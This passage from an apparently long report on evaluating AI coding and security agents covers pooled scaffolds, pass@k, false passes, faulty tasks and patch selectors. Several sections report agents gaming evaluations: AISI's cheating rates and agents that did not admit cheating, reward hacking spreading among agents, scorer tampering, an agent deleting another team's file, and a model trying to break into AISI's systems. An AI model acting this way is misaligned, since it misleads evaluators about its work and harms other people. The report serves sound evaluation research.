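where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a given model, the scaffold with the highest ability then has the highest chance on every task. Replacing any other scaffold's run with one of its runs can only reduce the chance of a miss. If this model were exactly right, no pool of k scaffolds could have a higher expected union than k runs of the best one.

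The predictive model did well when Ge and colleagues tested it on combinations of AI model and scaffold that were absent from its training data, although each part had appeared in other combinations. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen pass a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would score 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 0.930, compared with 0.852 for predicting from each task's average pass rate alone and 0.949 for a version fitted to all the data.

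These results support adding the two abilities together, but they aren't evidence that scaffolds lack specialities. The version fitted to all the data also gives each agent a single ability and each task a single difficulty, so it too would miss a scaffold that suited certain tasks. Knowing which tasks are hard already provides most of the predictive power. Ge and colleagues warn that the abilities may stop being independent as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

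Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the terms that the additive model omits. They analysed 29,923 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Their statistical model has a term for each pairing of task and scaffold, which captures whether the scaffold does unusually well or badly on that task, and a similar term for each pairing of task and model.

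They measured both in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. The task-by-scaffold term has a standard deviation of 1.03 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.14), and the task-by-model term has one of 0.88. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the scaffold term has the larger variance. The scaffold's particular strengths therefore probably affect which tasks an agent solves at least as much as the model's do.

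On a task with even odds, a shift of 1.03 raises the chance of a pass to 74% or lowers it to 26%. If scaffolds were equally strong overall but varied this much on such tasks, two runs of one scaffold would cover about 70% of the tasks, and one run each of two scaffolds would cover 75%. The advantage would be smaller on very easy and very hard tasks, and difficulty varies far more than these shifts, with a standard deviation of 2.41. These estimates suggest that mixing equally strong scaffolds has a real benefit, but a modest one for the second attempt.

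Lucky runs are unlikely to explain the task-by-scaffold term, because it reflects results that many models share on the same task in the same scaffold. But the term may overstate how much general coding scaffolds differ from one another, since each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, usually a general one and one or two built for that benchmark. If a scaffold's tool failed on certain tasks, that would also look like the scaffold being less suited to those tasks. And because few combinations of model, task and scaffold had repeated runs, Hardy and colleagues could not separate luck from cases where one model does well on one task only in one scaffold. A pool built around a single model also depends on those cases.

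The additive model also implies that scaffolds rank in the same order for every model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models each ran in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on 642 tasks. Pi scored highest with GLM-5.3 but lowest with Kimi K3 and Inkling. Chance could explain the order with GLM-5.3, where Pi led mini-SWE-agent by about six tasks. It is much less likely to explain the result with Inkling, where Pi trailed OpenCode by 7.5 points.

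*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) also found that the ranking of scaffolds depends on the model, and that a single model's scores can differ by up to 29.8 points across scaffolds. At the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, however, lower-scoring agents mostly solve tasks that higher-scoring agents also solve. The leading agents all solve the same 285 of 500 tasks and all fail the same 51. An index of this nesting is 0.935, while their scores alone would imply 0.774. Pooling strong agents on that benchmark therefore leaves little room for their specialities to add new solves.

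### How to separate scaffolds from luck

The remedy is to run every scaffold on every task several times, or at least twice. Two runs each of scaffolds A and B give one repeated pair per scaffold and four mixed pairs, each with two attempts per task. Suppose the repeated pairs cover 60% and 56% of the tasks, and the mixed pairs cover 63% on average. The mixed average is five percentage points above the repeated pairs' average of 58%, which suggests that the scaffolds differ in some way. It is also three points above the better repeated pair, so running each scaffold once is a better use of two attempts than running either one twice.

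Liu and Han's test of two Qwen models used this minimum of two runs per scaffold. The second run was enough to show that in most repeated disagreements between scaffolds, neither scaffold did consistently better. With one run per scaffold, every disagreement would have looked like evidence of different strengths.

For a pool of k scaffolds, the evaluator needs at least k runs of each scaffold per task to calculate its pass@k with the formula above. For the mixed pool, the evaluator multiplies the scaffolds' observed failure rates on each task and subtracts the product from one. This needs no correction for a small number of runs, because the rates come from independent sets of runs. The comparison should include uneven splits, such as three runs of Codex and one of CAI, because one of these may be the best plan.

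Evaluators should compare scaffold pools with repeated runs at equal attempts and, separately, at equal cost, because matching attempts favours expensive scaffolds and matching cost favours cheap ones. On Cybench, the four-scaffold pool should be compared with four Codex passes when matching attempts and with five when matching cost. Evaluators should also state what counts as an attempt. GCAI's logs, for example, contain up to eleven numbered tries for what the solve table records as one run.

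As with choosing a subset, the evaluator should score the scaffold chosen for repetition on held-out tasks, so that lucky runs don't inflate its result.

Resampling gives a margin of error for the difference between the two strategies. The evaluator draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping related tasks together. For each drawn task, the evaluator also resamples each scaffold's recorded runs, again allowing repeats, then recalculates the difference. After several thousand rounds, the spread of the results shows how much the difference depends on which tasks and runs the test happened to include. Resampled runs contain duplicates, which make repeated runs look less useful than they are, so the evaluator should take the width of the interval from the resamples but centre it on the original estimate.

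Running all four scaffolds five times on the 33 Cybench challenges would cost about $44,000 at the study's prices. Evaluators could save some of that by stopping repeats early on tasks that every scaffold keeps passing. They should keep repeating tasks that every scaffold has failed, because no scaffold solved ezmaze until the second round.

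## False passes and faulty tasks in pooled results

Comparing a pool with repeated runs still counts every recorded pass as a real solution. Some are *false passes*, runs that the grader marks as passes although the agent did not properly solve the task. For example, the agent may have found the answer in a file or written a repair that passes weak tests by luck. False passes can be common even in a single run, as when 6.5 points of GLM-5.3's CyberGym score came from unintended flaws.

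A task is in the union if at least one scaffold passes it, so when the grader wrongly fails a good run, the error has no effect if another scaffold passes the task. But if the grader wrongly passes a bad run, the task stays in the union even if every other scaffold fails it.

### How false passes add up

Suppose none of the scaffolds can properly solve a certain task, but each run has a probability q of a false pass. If the k runs are independent, the chance that at least one of them puts the task in the union has the same form as pass@k:

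1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q is 2%, the chance of at least one false pass on a task is 2% for one run, about 8% for four and about 18% for ten. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks where ten scaffolds can properly solve 600 between them, about 73 of the other 400 would enter the union through false passes, raising union coverage from 60% to 67%. The scaffolds' average score would rise by less than two percentage points.

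False passes distort the marginal gains of late-added scaffolds most, because genuine gains usually shrink as the pool grows. In this example, the first scaffold would add eight false solves and the tenth would still add almost seven. If the tenth scaffold properly solved three new tasks, about two thirds of its apparent marginal gain would be false.

The result changes if all the scaffolds find the same loophole. Suppose 2% of the unsolvable tasks have the answer in a readable file, and every scaffold finds it. Each run still has a false-pass rate of 2%, but ten runs together produce no more false passes than one. The union is less inflated, but the errors are harder to notice because they look like easy tasks that every scaffold solves. In an intermediate case, 10% of the tasks have a loophole that each run exploits one time in five. The rate per run is again 2%, and ten runs falsely pass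 about 9% of the tasks. The formula overestimates the inflation when some tasks are easier to cheat on than others.

Agents that see each other's work can also copy a cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, as did 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. Running the scaffolds separately prevents this copying, although separate runs of one model may still find the same loophole.

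### Two sets of results in the Cybench paper

The Cybench study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues contains two sets of results for the same four scaffolds, model and 33 challenges. One set is in the main tables, and the other is in the appendix table used earlier to show how greedy selection can fail.

| | Main results | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | 18 |
| Codex | 15 | 20 |
| GCAI | 10 | 17 |
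| CAI | 7 | 19 |
| **Union** | **17** | **29** |
| Gain over the best single scaffold | 2 | 9 |
| Exclusive solves | 3 | 7 |
| Expected union if passes were independent | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| Total cost | $8,841 | $3,312 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues do not explain the difference. They label the main record of solves "post-fix anti-cheat", which suggests but does not prove that the appendix figures come from an earlier campaign with weaker protection against cheating. The different costs do show that the two sets come from different runs.

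CAI's solve count differs most between the appendix (19) and the main results (7). A list of times and costs per challenge, which fits the appendix figures, suggests why. Nineteen of CAI's runs cost less than $5. The other 14 either came close to its $10 cap or have no recorded cost, so the 19 cheap runs are probably its 19 solves. Eight of them were on challenges that no scaffold solved in the main results, and CAI finished each of these in under 90 seconds for 35 cents or less. One was a cryptography challenge called diffecient, on which Claude Code and GCAI each used the full 90 minutes and roughly $90 to $100. Finding the flag in a file would explain such short runs.

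Speed alone doesn't prove cheating. In a later run where the scaffolds could share notes, CAI read none of them but solved two of the same eight challenges, each in under five minutes. According to the paper, its protections also applied to that run. Either CAI can sometimes solve these challenges quickly, or the protections left some other way to get the flags.

The study's other results without shared notes are closer to the lower total, with 16 solves in three attempts per challenge and 17 when the scaffolds ran side by side.

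The two sets of figures support different conclusions about pooling. In the appendix figures, the union beats the best single scaffold by nine challenges and is close to what independent passes would produce, so the scaffolds seem to have very different strengths. In the main figures, the gain is only two challenges, and the scaffolds mostly solve the same ones. False passes could explain the difference. Reading a flag from a file requires no skill in cryptography, so passes would depend less on how hard a challenge is, and the solve sets would overlap less.

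The paper's discussion section uses the appendix figures for exclusive solves, which are four for CAI, two for GCAI, one for Claude Code and none for Codex. Its advice to add GCAI to a pool is also based on these figures, and the main results don't support it. The two sets of results also differ on individual challenges. Only CAI solved back_to_the_past in the main results, but all four scaffolds solved it according to another passage based on the older figures.

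There seems to be no corrected version of the paper. Alias Robotics' *CSI multi-scaffold orchestration*, an article promoting the company's software, repeats the contradiction. It describes Codex as the only scaffold to solve the challenge noisier_crc, but puts Codex's unique value at "exactly zero".

The protections could also have lowered the scores by making some challenges impossible. Besides locking the list of flags, the team's software deleted any file on the target machine that contained the flag's exact text, and in some capture-the-flag exercises the intended attack ends with reading such a file. The 33 challenges had passed automated checks, but the paper doesn't specify whether the flag files had been removed when those checks ran.

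### Weak tests in SWE-bench

A wrong repair can pass weak tests even when the agent made no attempt to cheat. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched for weak tests in SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for each issue, at an average cost of $1.60, and ran them on the project's own repair and on agents' repairs from the public leaderboards. Whenever an agent's repair behaved differently from the project's, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were too weak.

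One issue required the plotting library seaborn to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test used only data in which x and y were missing from the same rows. A repair by IBM's agent passed this test but produced an error when only x was missing from a row.

The team found 36 issues whose tests were insufficient, 23 of them in Lite and 26 in Verified, with some in both. They also fixed faults in the program that reads the test logs, which had missed or misread some results. In total, they found 345 submitted repairs that the benchmark had wrongly passed. Correcting the grades changed 18 rankings on the Lite leaderboard and 11 on the Verified one.

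Every scaffold is graded with the same weak tests, so these false passes tend to concentrate on a few issues. Five GPT-4o scaffolds together solved 184 Lite issues, and the weak tests that Yu and colleagues found could account for at most 23 of those solves. The number would be lower if any scaffold properly fixed one of those 23 issues. But GPT-4o probably didn't expose every weak test, so more than 23 of the 184 could be false.

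### How often agents cheat

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured attempted cheating in its capture-the-flag tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action taken to reach the goal by an unintended route. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target and probed the evaluation software for answers. A language model reviewed the run records, and AISI checked this reviewer against examples that people had identified.

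Every model that AISI tested attempted to cheat in some runs. The rate was 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). These figures are lower bounds because the reviewer can miss attempts, but attempts often fail, so they don't always produce false passes. AISI also reads the records by hand before it publishes capability results and knows of no cheat that it has missed. Asking the agents afterwards can't replace this review, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

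The security startup Gray Swan published a more recent comparison of 20 models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

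The next table shows the cheating rates for four of the models. It also shows the chance that at least one run in a pool would involve cheating if runs were independent and the rate were the same on every task.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one of 4 runs | At least one of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 3% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 28% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 56% | 87% |
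| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 98% | Over 99% |

These figures are not estimates of false passes in a pool, because a grader or reviewer may catch the cheating, and some cheating, such as deleting another team's file, may not affect the grade. The pooled figures are also too high if cheating is much more common in some scenarios than in others. They still show that evaluators need to check far more cases when they pool ten runs than when they use one, even with a model that rarely cheats.

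The scaffold can also affect the rate. A web search tool may lead an agent to a published solution. Hamin and Edelman call this *solution contamination* when the agent would not have that information in the situation the test imitates. If only one scaffold in the pool has such a tool, the contaminated passes may look like a strength unique to that scaffold.

Evaluators can measure cheating directly by planting loopholes in tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to an existing set of command-line tasks in a way that lets software detect their use. Running every scaffold on tasks like these would show how often each one cheats and whether different scaffolds exploit the same loopholes.

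### Tasks that no scaffold can pass

Broken tasks cause the opposite error, false failures. A test may require something that the task description never mentions, or a file may be missing. Such a task counts against every scaffold, and adding scaffolds to the pool doesn't correct the error.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, Florian Brand and Jean-Stanislas Denain looked for faulty tasks in the benchmark. They examined the five leading leaderboard submissions, which combined various models and scaffolds. Of the 500 issues, 85 were not solved by any of the five. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid because the description was unclear or the tests were too restrictive.

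They applied a strict standard to get an upper estimate. In one issue they counted as invalid, the description mentioned a fault with negative hours, while the tests also checked negative minutes. One might reasonably expect a programmer to fix both.

If the 40 issues were typical of the 85 unsolved ones, about 30 of the 85 were invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. If the same rate applies to issues that only one or two submissions solved, the total rises to 10%. Brand and Denain conclude that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark is faulty.

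Removing faulty tasks can noticeably change union coverage. The five submissions together solved 415 of the 500 issues, or 83%. Without 30 invalid issues, they would have solved 415 of 470, or 88%. As agents solve more of the valid tasks, invalid ones make up a growing share of the unsolved tasks. More recently, the leading agents on the same benchmark all failed the same 51 issues. If most of the estimated 30 invalid issues are still among them, at least half of the 51 may be of little use for measuring what the models can do.

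A broken task can also encourage cheating. AISI accidentally misconfigured one of its tests, making it unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Any pass on an impossible task is false. A pass on a task with missing information is also suspect, because the agent may have remembered the published solution from training.

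### Choosing which results to review

Few evaluators can read the record of every run in a large pool, but they can use the solve table to find the tasks where errors are most likely and review those manually. Some tasks that no scaffold solved may be broken, and some exclusive solves may be false passes. In the earlier example with ten runs and a 2% rate of independent false passes, 91% of the tasks that wrongly entered the union would have exactly one passing run. In the main Cybench results, evaluators would review 19 of the 33 challenges, made up of 16 unsolved challenges and three exclusive solves.

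For an unsolved task, reviewers should first run a known correct solution through the grader. If that solution fails, the task or the grader is faulty. If it passes, they should check that the task description states everything the tests require and that the agents had the necessary files and enough time. For an exclusive solve, reviewers should read the full record of the run to see how the agent reached its answer, then repeat the run. A failed repeat does not prove that the first pass was false, since a legitimate solve can also depend on luck.

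When the unsolved list is very long, evaluators can review a random sample of it. The four CyberGym scaffolds left about 1,230 tasks unsolved, most of them probably because GPT-4.1 was too weak. A stronger pool leaves fewer tasks unsolved, and a larger share of those is likely to be faulty.

The short list misses loopholes that several scaffolds use, because the tasks with those loopholes have many passes. Evaluators should also check a random sample of tasks that two or more scaffolds passed. If 30 such tasks contain no false passes, the rate among the rest is probably below 10%. An automatic reviewer, like the one AISI uses, can search all the remaining records for suspicious actions.

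When reviewers find a loophole, they should close it and rerun every scaffold on that task, because an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. They should correct the individual scores along with the union, or the gain from pooling will be wrong. Checking only the passes can only lower the union, and removing only the broken unsolved tasks can only raise its percentage. Evaluators should therefore do both and publish the figures from before and after the review.

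## Can a working system reach the union?

Evaluators calculate the union after grading, when they know which runs passed. A working system has to submit one answer per task without knowing that.

In the invented table with the leap-day crash, the union is the four tasks that at least one scaffold solved in past runs. Given the three repairs for the crash, an oracle selector would always submit scaffold B's, the one that passed. A real selector sees the same repairs without the grades, so it might submit A's. Neither can beat the union, because each only submits a finished run. Scaffolds that share their work while running might beat it, because sharing changes the runs. A hint from B might help A pass a task that it failed alone, and the group might even solve task 5, which no scaffold solved alone. A misleading hint might also make the group fail task 1.

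### When success checks itself

On some tasks, a system can confirm a correct answer immediately. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the agent submits a string and learns whether it is the flag. The system can therefore run the scaffolds in parallel and stop them all when one submits the right answer. It doesn't have to choose between candidate answers, so if the scaffolds have the same time and resources as in separate runs, the system's expected score equals the pool's expected union.

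The side-by-side Cybench runs by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues were a race of this kind. The four scaffolds solved 17 challenges in 24.0 hours, compared with 91.5 hours when run one after another. The race was also faster than Claude Code alone, which took 26.8 hours to solve 15 challenges, but it cost about $2,200 more. GCAI found the flag first on seven challenges, Claude Code and Codex on four each, and CAI on two. GCAI had added nothing to the union, so a scaffold that doesn't increase coverage can still save time.

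A race stops at the first answer its check accepts, so a wrong answer that passes the check ends the race even if another scaffold was about to find the right one. Some checks are also incomplete outside a benchmark. In a CyberGym task, anyone with the flawed program can see whether an input crashes it, but nobody can test that input on the repaired program until a repair exists. A developer fixing an ordinary software bug has no equivalent of the benchmark's hidden tests and must choose among several plausible patches without them.

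### Choosing among candidates

The choice matters only on *mixed tasks*, where some candidates pass and others fail. Let I be the share of tasks that every candidate passes, U the union as a share of all tasks, and s the share of mixed tasks on which the selector picks a passing candidate. The selector's score is

I + s(U − I)

For an oracle selector, s is 1. Picking at random gives the average score.

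Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the selector for their ten coding agents. For each patch, it read the issue, the relevant code, and the code before and after the change. It then explained the issue and the patch, looked for conflicts with other code, and gave a score from 1 to 10. The system averaged ten scores per patch and submitted the patch with the highest average, without ever running the code.

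This selector solved 35.7% of the issues. The agents averaged 26.6% and their union reached 54.3%, so the selector closed 33% of the gap between the average and the union. Since 4.7% of the issues were solved by all ten agents, the selector picked a passing patch on about 62% of the mixed issues (s), compared with 44% for a random choice.

The selector already scored 35.0% with the first five candidates, which accounted for most of the improvement. Adding five more agents raised the union by six points but the selected score by less than one. Each new agent can add a correct patch for an issue the others failed, but it also adds wrong patches for issues they solved. The share of mixed issues rose from 38% to about 50%, and the selector became slightly less accurate on them.

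Selection also reduced the advantage of using different agents over repeating one. The advantage was 16 points for the unions but nine for the selected scores. The best selected score from ten runs of one agent was 26.3%, for Moatless.

### How much of the gap selectors now close

*CodeMonkeys* (2025) tested a selector on a stronger pool, which had one patch per issue from each of five systems on SWE-bench Verified. The union was 80.8%, but the selector reached 66.2%, and a random choice would reach 60.9%. Developers also use selectors in their products. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), the Zencoder system runs four agents in parallel, and OpenAI's o3-mini picks one of their patches.

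More recent selectors gather evidence by running the candidates. *TestGRAD* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a selector in which a language model writes and revises tests until at least one passes on some patches and fails on others. A separate model call then uses the results to choose a patch. A test that separates two patches doesn't by itself show which one is right. With four agents on SWE-bench Verified, the average score was 79.2%, the selector's score was 84.2% and the union was 87.0%, so the selector closed 64% of the gap between the average and the union. It chose correctly on about 70 of the 84 mixed issues.

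Running the code seems to have been essential. He and colleagues gave the same patches to a language-model judge that ran no tests, and it did no better than random choice with any of three models. Choosing the patch that passed the most generated tests gave 80.8%. That count is an imperfect guide because a wrong patch can pass many weak tests and a correct one can fail an outdated test.

Adding a fifth and sixth agent raised the union to 88.0% but lowered the selected score to 83.4%, so the selector closed only 51% of the gap. Four was the best of the six pool sizes tried on the same 500 issues, so the 64% may be slightly too high.

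The reported gain of five points over the best single agent is probably also too large. For any two agents, the share of issues that both solved plus the share that at least one solved equals the sum of their scores. For the first two agents, these shares are 76.8% and 82.8%. The first agent scored 79.2%, so the second must have scored 80.4%, which reduces the gain to 3.8 points.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, chose among six agents' patches without running code or using a language model. Their program, PatchFusion, groups patches that change the same files in similar ways and picks a representative from the leading group. It then looks for individual edits that appear in at least two patches and may rebuild the chosen patch from them. PatchFusion solved 426 of the 500 issues. A random choice would have solved 388 on average, the best agent solved 396,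 and the union was 443.

PatchFusion can also solve issues outside the union. One bug in the web framework Django started a database shell without the settings it should have inherited. The fix required changes in two places. Three of the six agents' patches contained only the first change and three contained only the second, so all six failed. PatchFusion combined the two changes into a patch that passed.

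Combining patches is harder than this example suggests. When Yang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write a final patch from the same candidates, it solved 317 issues, compared with 396 when it had to choose an existing patch. Of the patches it wrote, 96 could not be applied to the code. PatchFusion avoids many such errors by reusing only repeated edits, but repetition is a good guide only if agents repeat correct edits more often than wrong ones. Scaffolds that use the same model may be more likely to repeat the same mistake.

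*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) pools runs from three models in one scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, whereas the usual pool has one model in several scaffolds. Its selector asks a language model to rate two runs at a time on a 20-step scale, then averages the 20 possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. This avoids most of the ties that come from taking the single most likely rating, but the selector judges only the record of each run and doesn't execute anything.

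The table compares the five results. The last column is the selected score minus the average, divided by the union minus the average.

| Study | Candidates | Average | Best single | Selected | Union | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 agents | 26.6% | 30.6% | 35.7% | 54.3% | 33% |
| *CodeMonkeys* | 5 systems | 60.9% | 62.8% | 66.2% | 80.8% | 27% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 3 models, 1 scaffold | 76.1% | 76.8% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
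| He and colleagues | 4 agents | 79.2% | 80.4% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 64% |
| Yang and colleagues | 6 agents | 77.6% | 79.2% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 69% |

The best recent selectors for coding agents thus close between half and two thirds of the gap, up from about a third in 2024. The first row uses SWE-bench Lite and the others use SWE-bench Verified, so the scores are not directly comparable. The gap has also narrowed because individual agents have improved. Pooling and selecting gained 5.1 points over the best single agent in 2024, and 3.8 and 6.0 points in the last two rows. None of these pools varied the scaffold while keeping the model fixed, so they don't show how much of a one-model union a selector could recover.

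### Why selectors still miss

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, tested a selector on five recorded runs of each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five runs passed on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, which left 36 mixed tasks. The selector identifies what the task requires, checks those requirements on the files each run left behind, and ranks the runs by the results. It picked a passing run on 30 of the 36 mixed tasks, for a total of 80 tasks against a union of 86. The total is somewhat generous, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied runs had passed.

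The six misses had three causes, with two tasks each:

- The selector approved a failing run after relying on evidence that the agent itself had produced.
- It rejected the only passing run because it read one clause of the task too literally.
- It could not run the decisive check, for example because its isolated environment could not run an image model that the check required.

A selector can be right to reject a run that the benchmark passed. One task asked for a fast routine to find the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and a matching eigenvector. The benchmark checked the answers on only one random matrix of each size, and the submitted routine passed. The selector tried 4,083 inputs and found a valid matrix on which the routine broke the condition stated in the task. Rejecting such a run can lower a selector's score because the union counts it as a solve, so a good selector should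 fall short of a union that contains false passes.

### Sharing notes on Cybench

A selector operates after the runs have finished. Sun and colleagues also tested their checker during runs, reporting failed checks to the agent while it was still working. The agent passed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with this feedback and 63 without it. But the runs took about ten times as long, and the test did not compare the results with those of an unaided agent given the same computing resources.

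On Cybench, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the four scaffolds side by side as in the race, but let them read and write a shared file of notes. The scaffolds solved 19 challenges in 20.2 hours for $5,480. That was two more challenges than in the race, 3.8 hours faster and $1,842 cheaper.

The union of one set of runs doesn't limit what the same scaffolds can solve in new runs. The race, for example, had already solved ezmaze, which was outside the original union. Yet the paper calls the union of 17 "the upper bound on coverage" for any method that leaves the individual scaffolds unchanged, and it presents the later result of 19 as exceeding that bound.

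The listed changes also don't add up. The paper names five challenges gained and one lost relative to the race's 17 solves, which would make 21. But one of the five was Claude Code's exclusive solve from the separate runs, which the scaffolds must also have solved in the race to reach 17. Without that gain, the total would be 20. If the scaffolds also failed ezmaze this time, it would be 19, but the paper doesn't say whether they did.

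Even as listed, the gains are weak evidence that the notes helped. Three of the five came from CAI, which neither read nor wrote notes. If CAI had failed those three challenges and no other scaffold had solved them, the total would have been 16, one fewer than in the race. The notes could have helped with the other two challenges. Codex solved one after 43 minutes, and Claude Code solved the other after 51. Both had read the notes file during the campaign, but the totals don't show whether a note led to either solve.

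There was only one trial with notes and one without. If notes made no difference, each changed result would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The savings in time and money aren't independent evidence. In the race, an unsolved challenge took 78 minutes longer on average than a solved one, so two more solves could account for up to 2.6 of the 3.8 hours saved.

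Sharing notes may still help, and running both versions several times under the same limits could show whether it does. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues are cautious about other ways of coordinating the scaffolds. Their first tests suggested that coordination was "largely nominal" when all the scaffolds used one model.

### Switching models within a run

Mixing can also happen within a single run. The SWE-bench team changed mini-SWE-agent to choose at random between OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at every turn, and left the rest of the scaffold unchanged. Each model continued from the full record of what both had done so far.

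On 50 randomly chosen issues from SWE-bench Verified, the mixture solved 39, while Sonnet 4 alone solved 33 and GPT-5 alone solved 32. It cost about 30 cents per issue, roughly midway between the two models' costs. In a test on all 500 issues, the models took strict turns and solved 333 (66.6%), again more than either had solved alone.

The other mixtures the team tried on the 50 issues did not show this benefit. GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31, one fewer than GPT-5 alone. GPT-5 mini with the weaker GPT-5 nano solved 20, between their separate scores of 32 and 16. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the successful pair lowered its score from 39 to 33. The team warns that 50 issues are a small sample, and the best of five mixtures likely owes some of its score to luck.

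A union of finished runs can't predict such a result, because neither model produced any of the mixed runs alone, so the mixture would need its own column in a solve table. The mixture solved more issues than either model, but not necessarily more than their union. The models solved 33 and 32 of the 50 issues, so together they could have covered anywhere from 33 to 50, and the team doesn't report how many issues both solved.

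## Does a single configuration understate capability?

Evaluators rarely compare scaffolds, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, so most readers see a model's score in only one. The argument that such a score understates what the model can do has four premises:

1. The evaluation asks what the model can do when people make a competent effort to get it to perform.
2. The scaffold changes which tasks the model solves.
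3. Another available scaffold lets the model solve tasks that it fails in the tested one.
4. The people whose use of the model matters could employ that other scaffold.

If all four premises hold, the single score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Each premise holds for only some evaluations.

### What the evaluation asks

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Using a scaffold is one way to do this. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also lists better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

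Some evaluations aren't meant to measure a model's best performance. A company that wants to know how often its booking assistant will reserve the right flight should test the assistant in the scaffold it will use. The result directly measures what the company cares about, rather than giving a lower bound on it. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, defines elicitation by the evaluation's objective and notes that the objective need not be the upper limit.

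However, a reader who sees the booking assistant's 60% on a leaderboard may take it as a measure of the model itself. The argument applies to that reading, even though it didn't apply to the original test.

A score can also understate a model's capability for reasons unrelated to the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues found an example in AssistantBench, a benchmark with an instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right answer but didn't submit it because it was unsure that its evidence was sufficient. Trying more scaffolds would not necessarily fix this, because the instruction is part of the task.

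### How much the scaffold changes the score

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the most careful test of several scaffolds on current general-assistant tasks. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

Five models each ran in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and using tools in a plain loop. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the model works in three separate roles, which split the task into parts, carry them out, and review the progress. In Planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools, then starts afresh with the plan and the tools. Each model-scaffold pair made three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2).

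The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models ended many of their runs early, so the Level 2 results appear both excluding those runs and counting them as failures.

| Model | Level 1, faulty runs left out | Level 2, faulty runs left out | Level 2, errors counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
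| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest difference is 28 points, for Opus 4.7 at Level 2, where it scored 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% in ReAct. That figure assumes the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the others. The fault occurred when an agent fetched a web page, so the lost runs may have been on harder questions than average, and the true difference could well be between 14 and 28 points.

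Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true at Level 1, where the difference shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. But at Level 2, Opus had the largest difference of the three, excluding faulty runs. A strong model may do well on easy questions in any scaffold simply because few failures remain to fix.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about the loop itself. ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool that the other two scaffolds had, and it lacked their text editor. Most of the difference for Opus is between ReAct and the other two, so tools may explain part of it. Starace also turned reasoning off for every model to control costs, contrary to the original plan. Making a model write a plan first may help less when the model already reasons before it acts.

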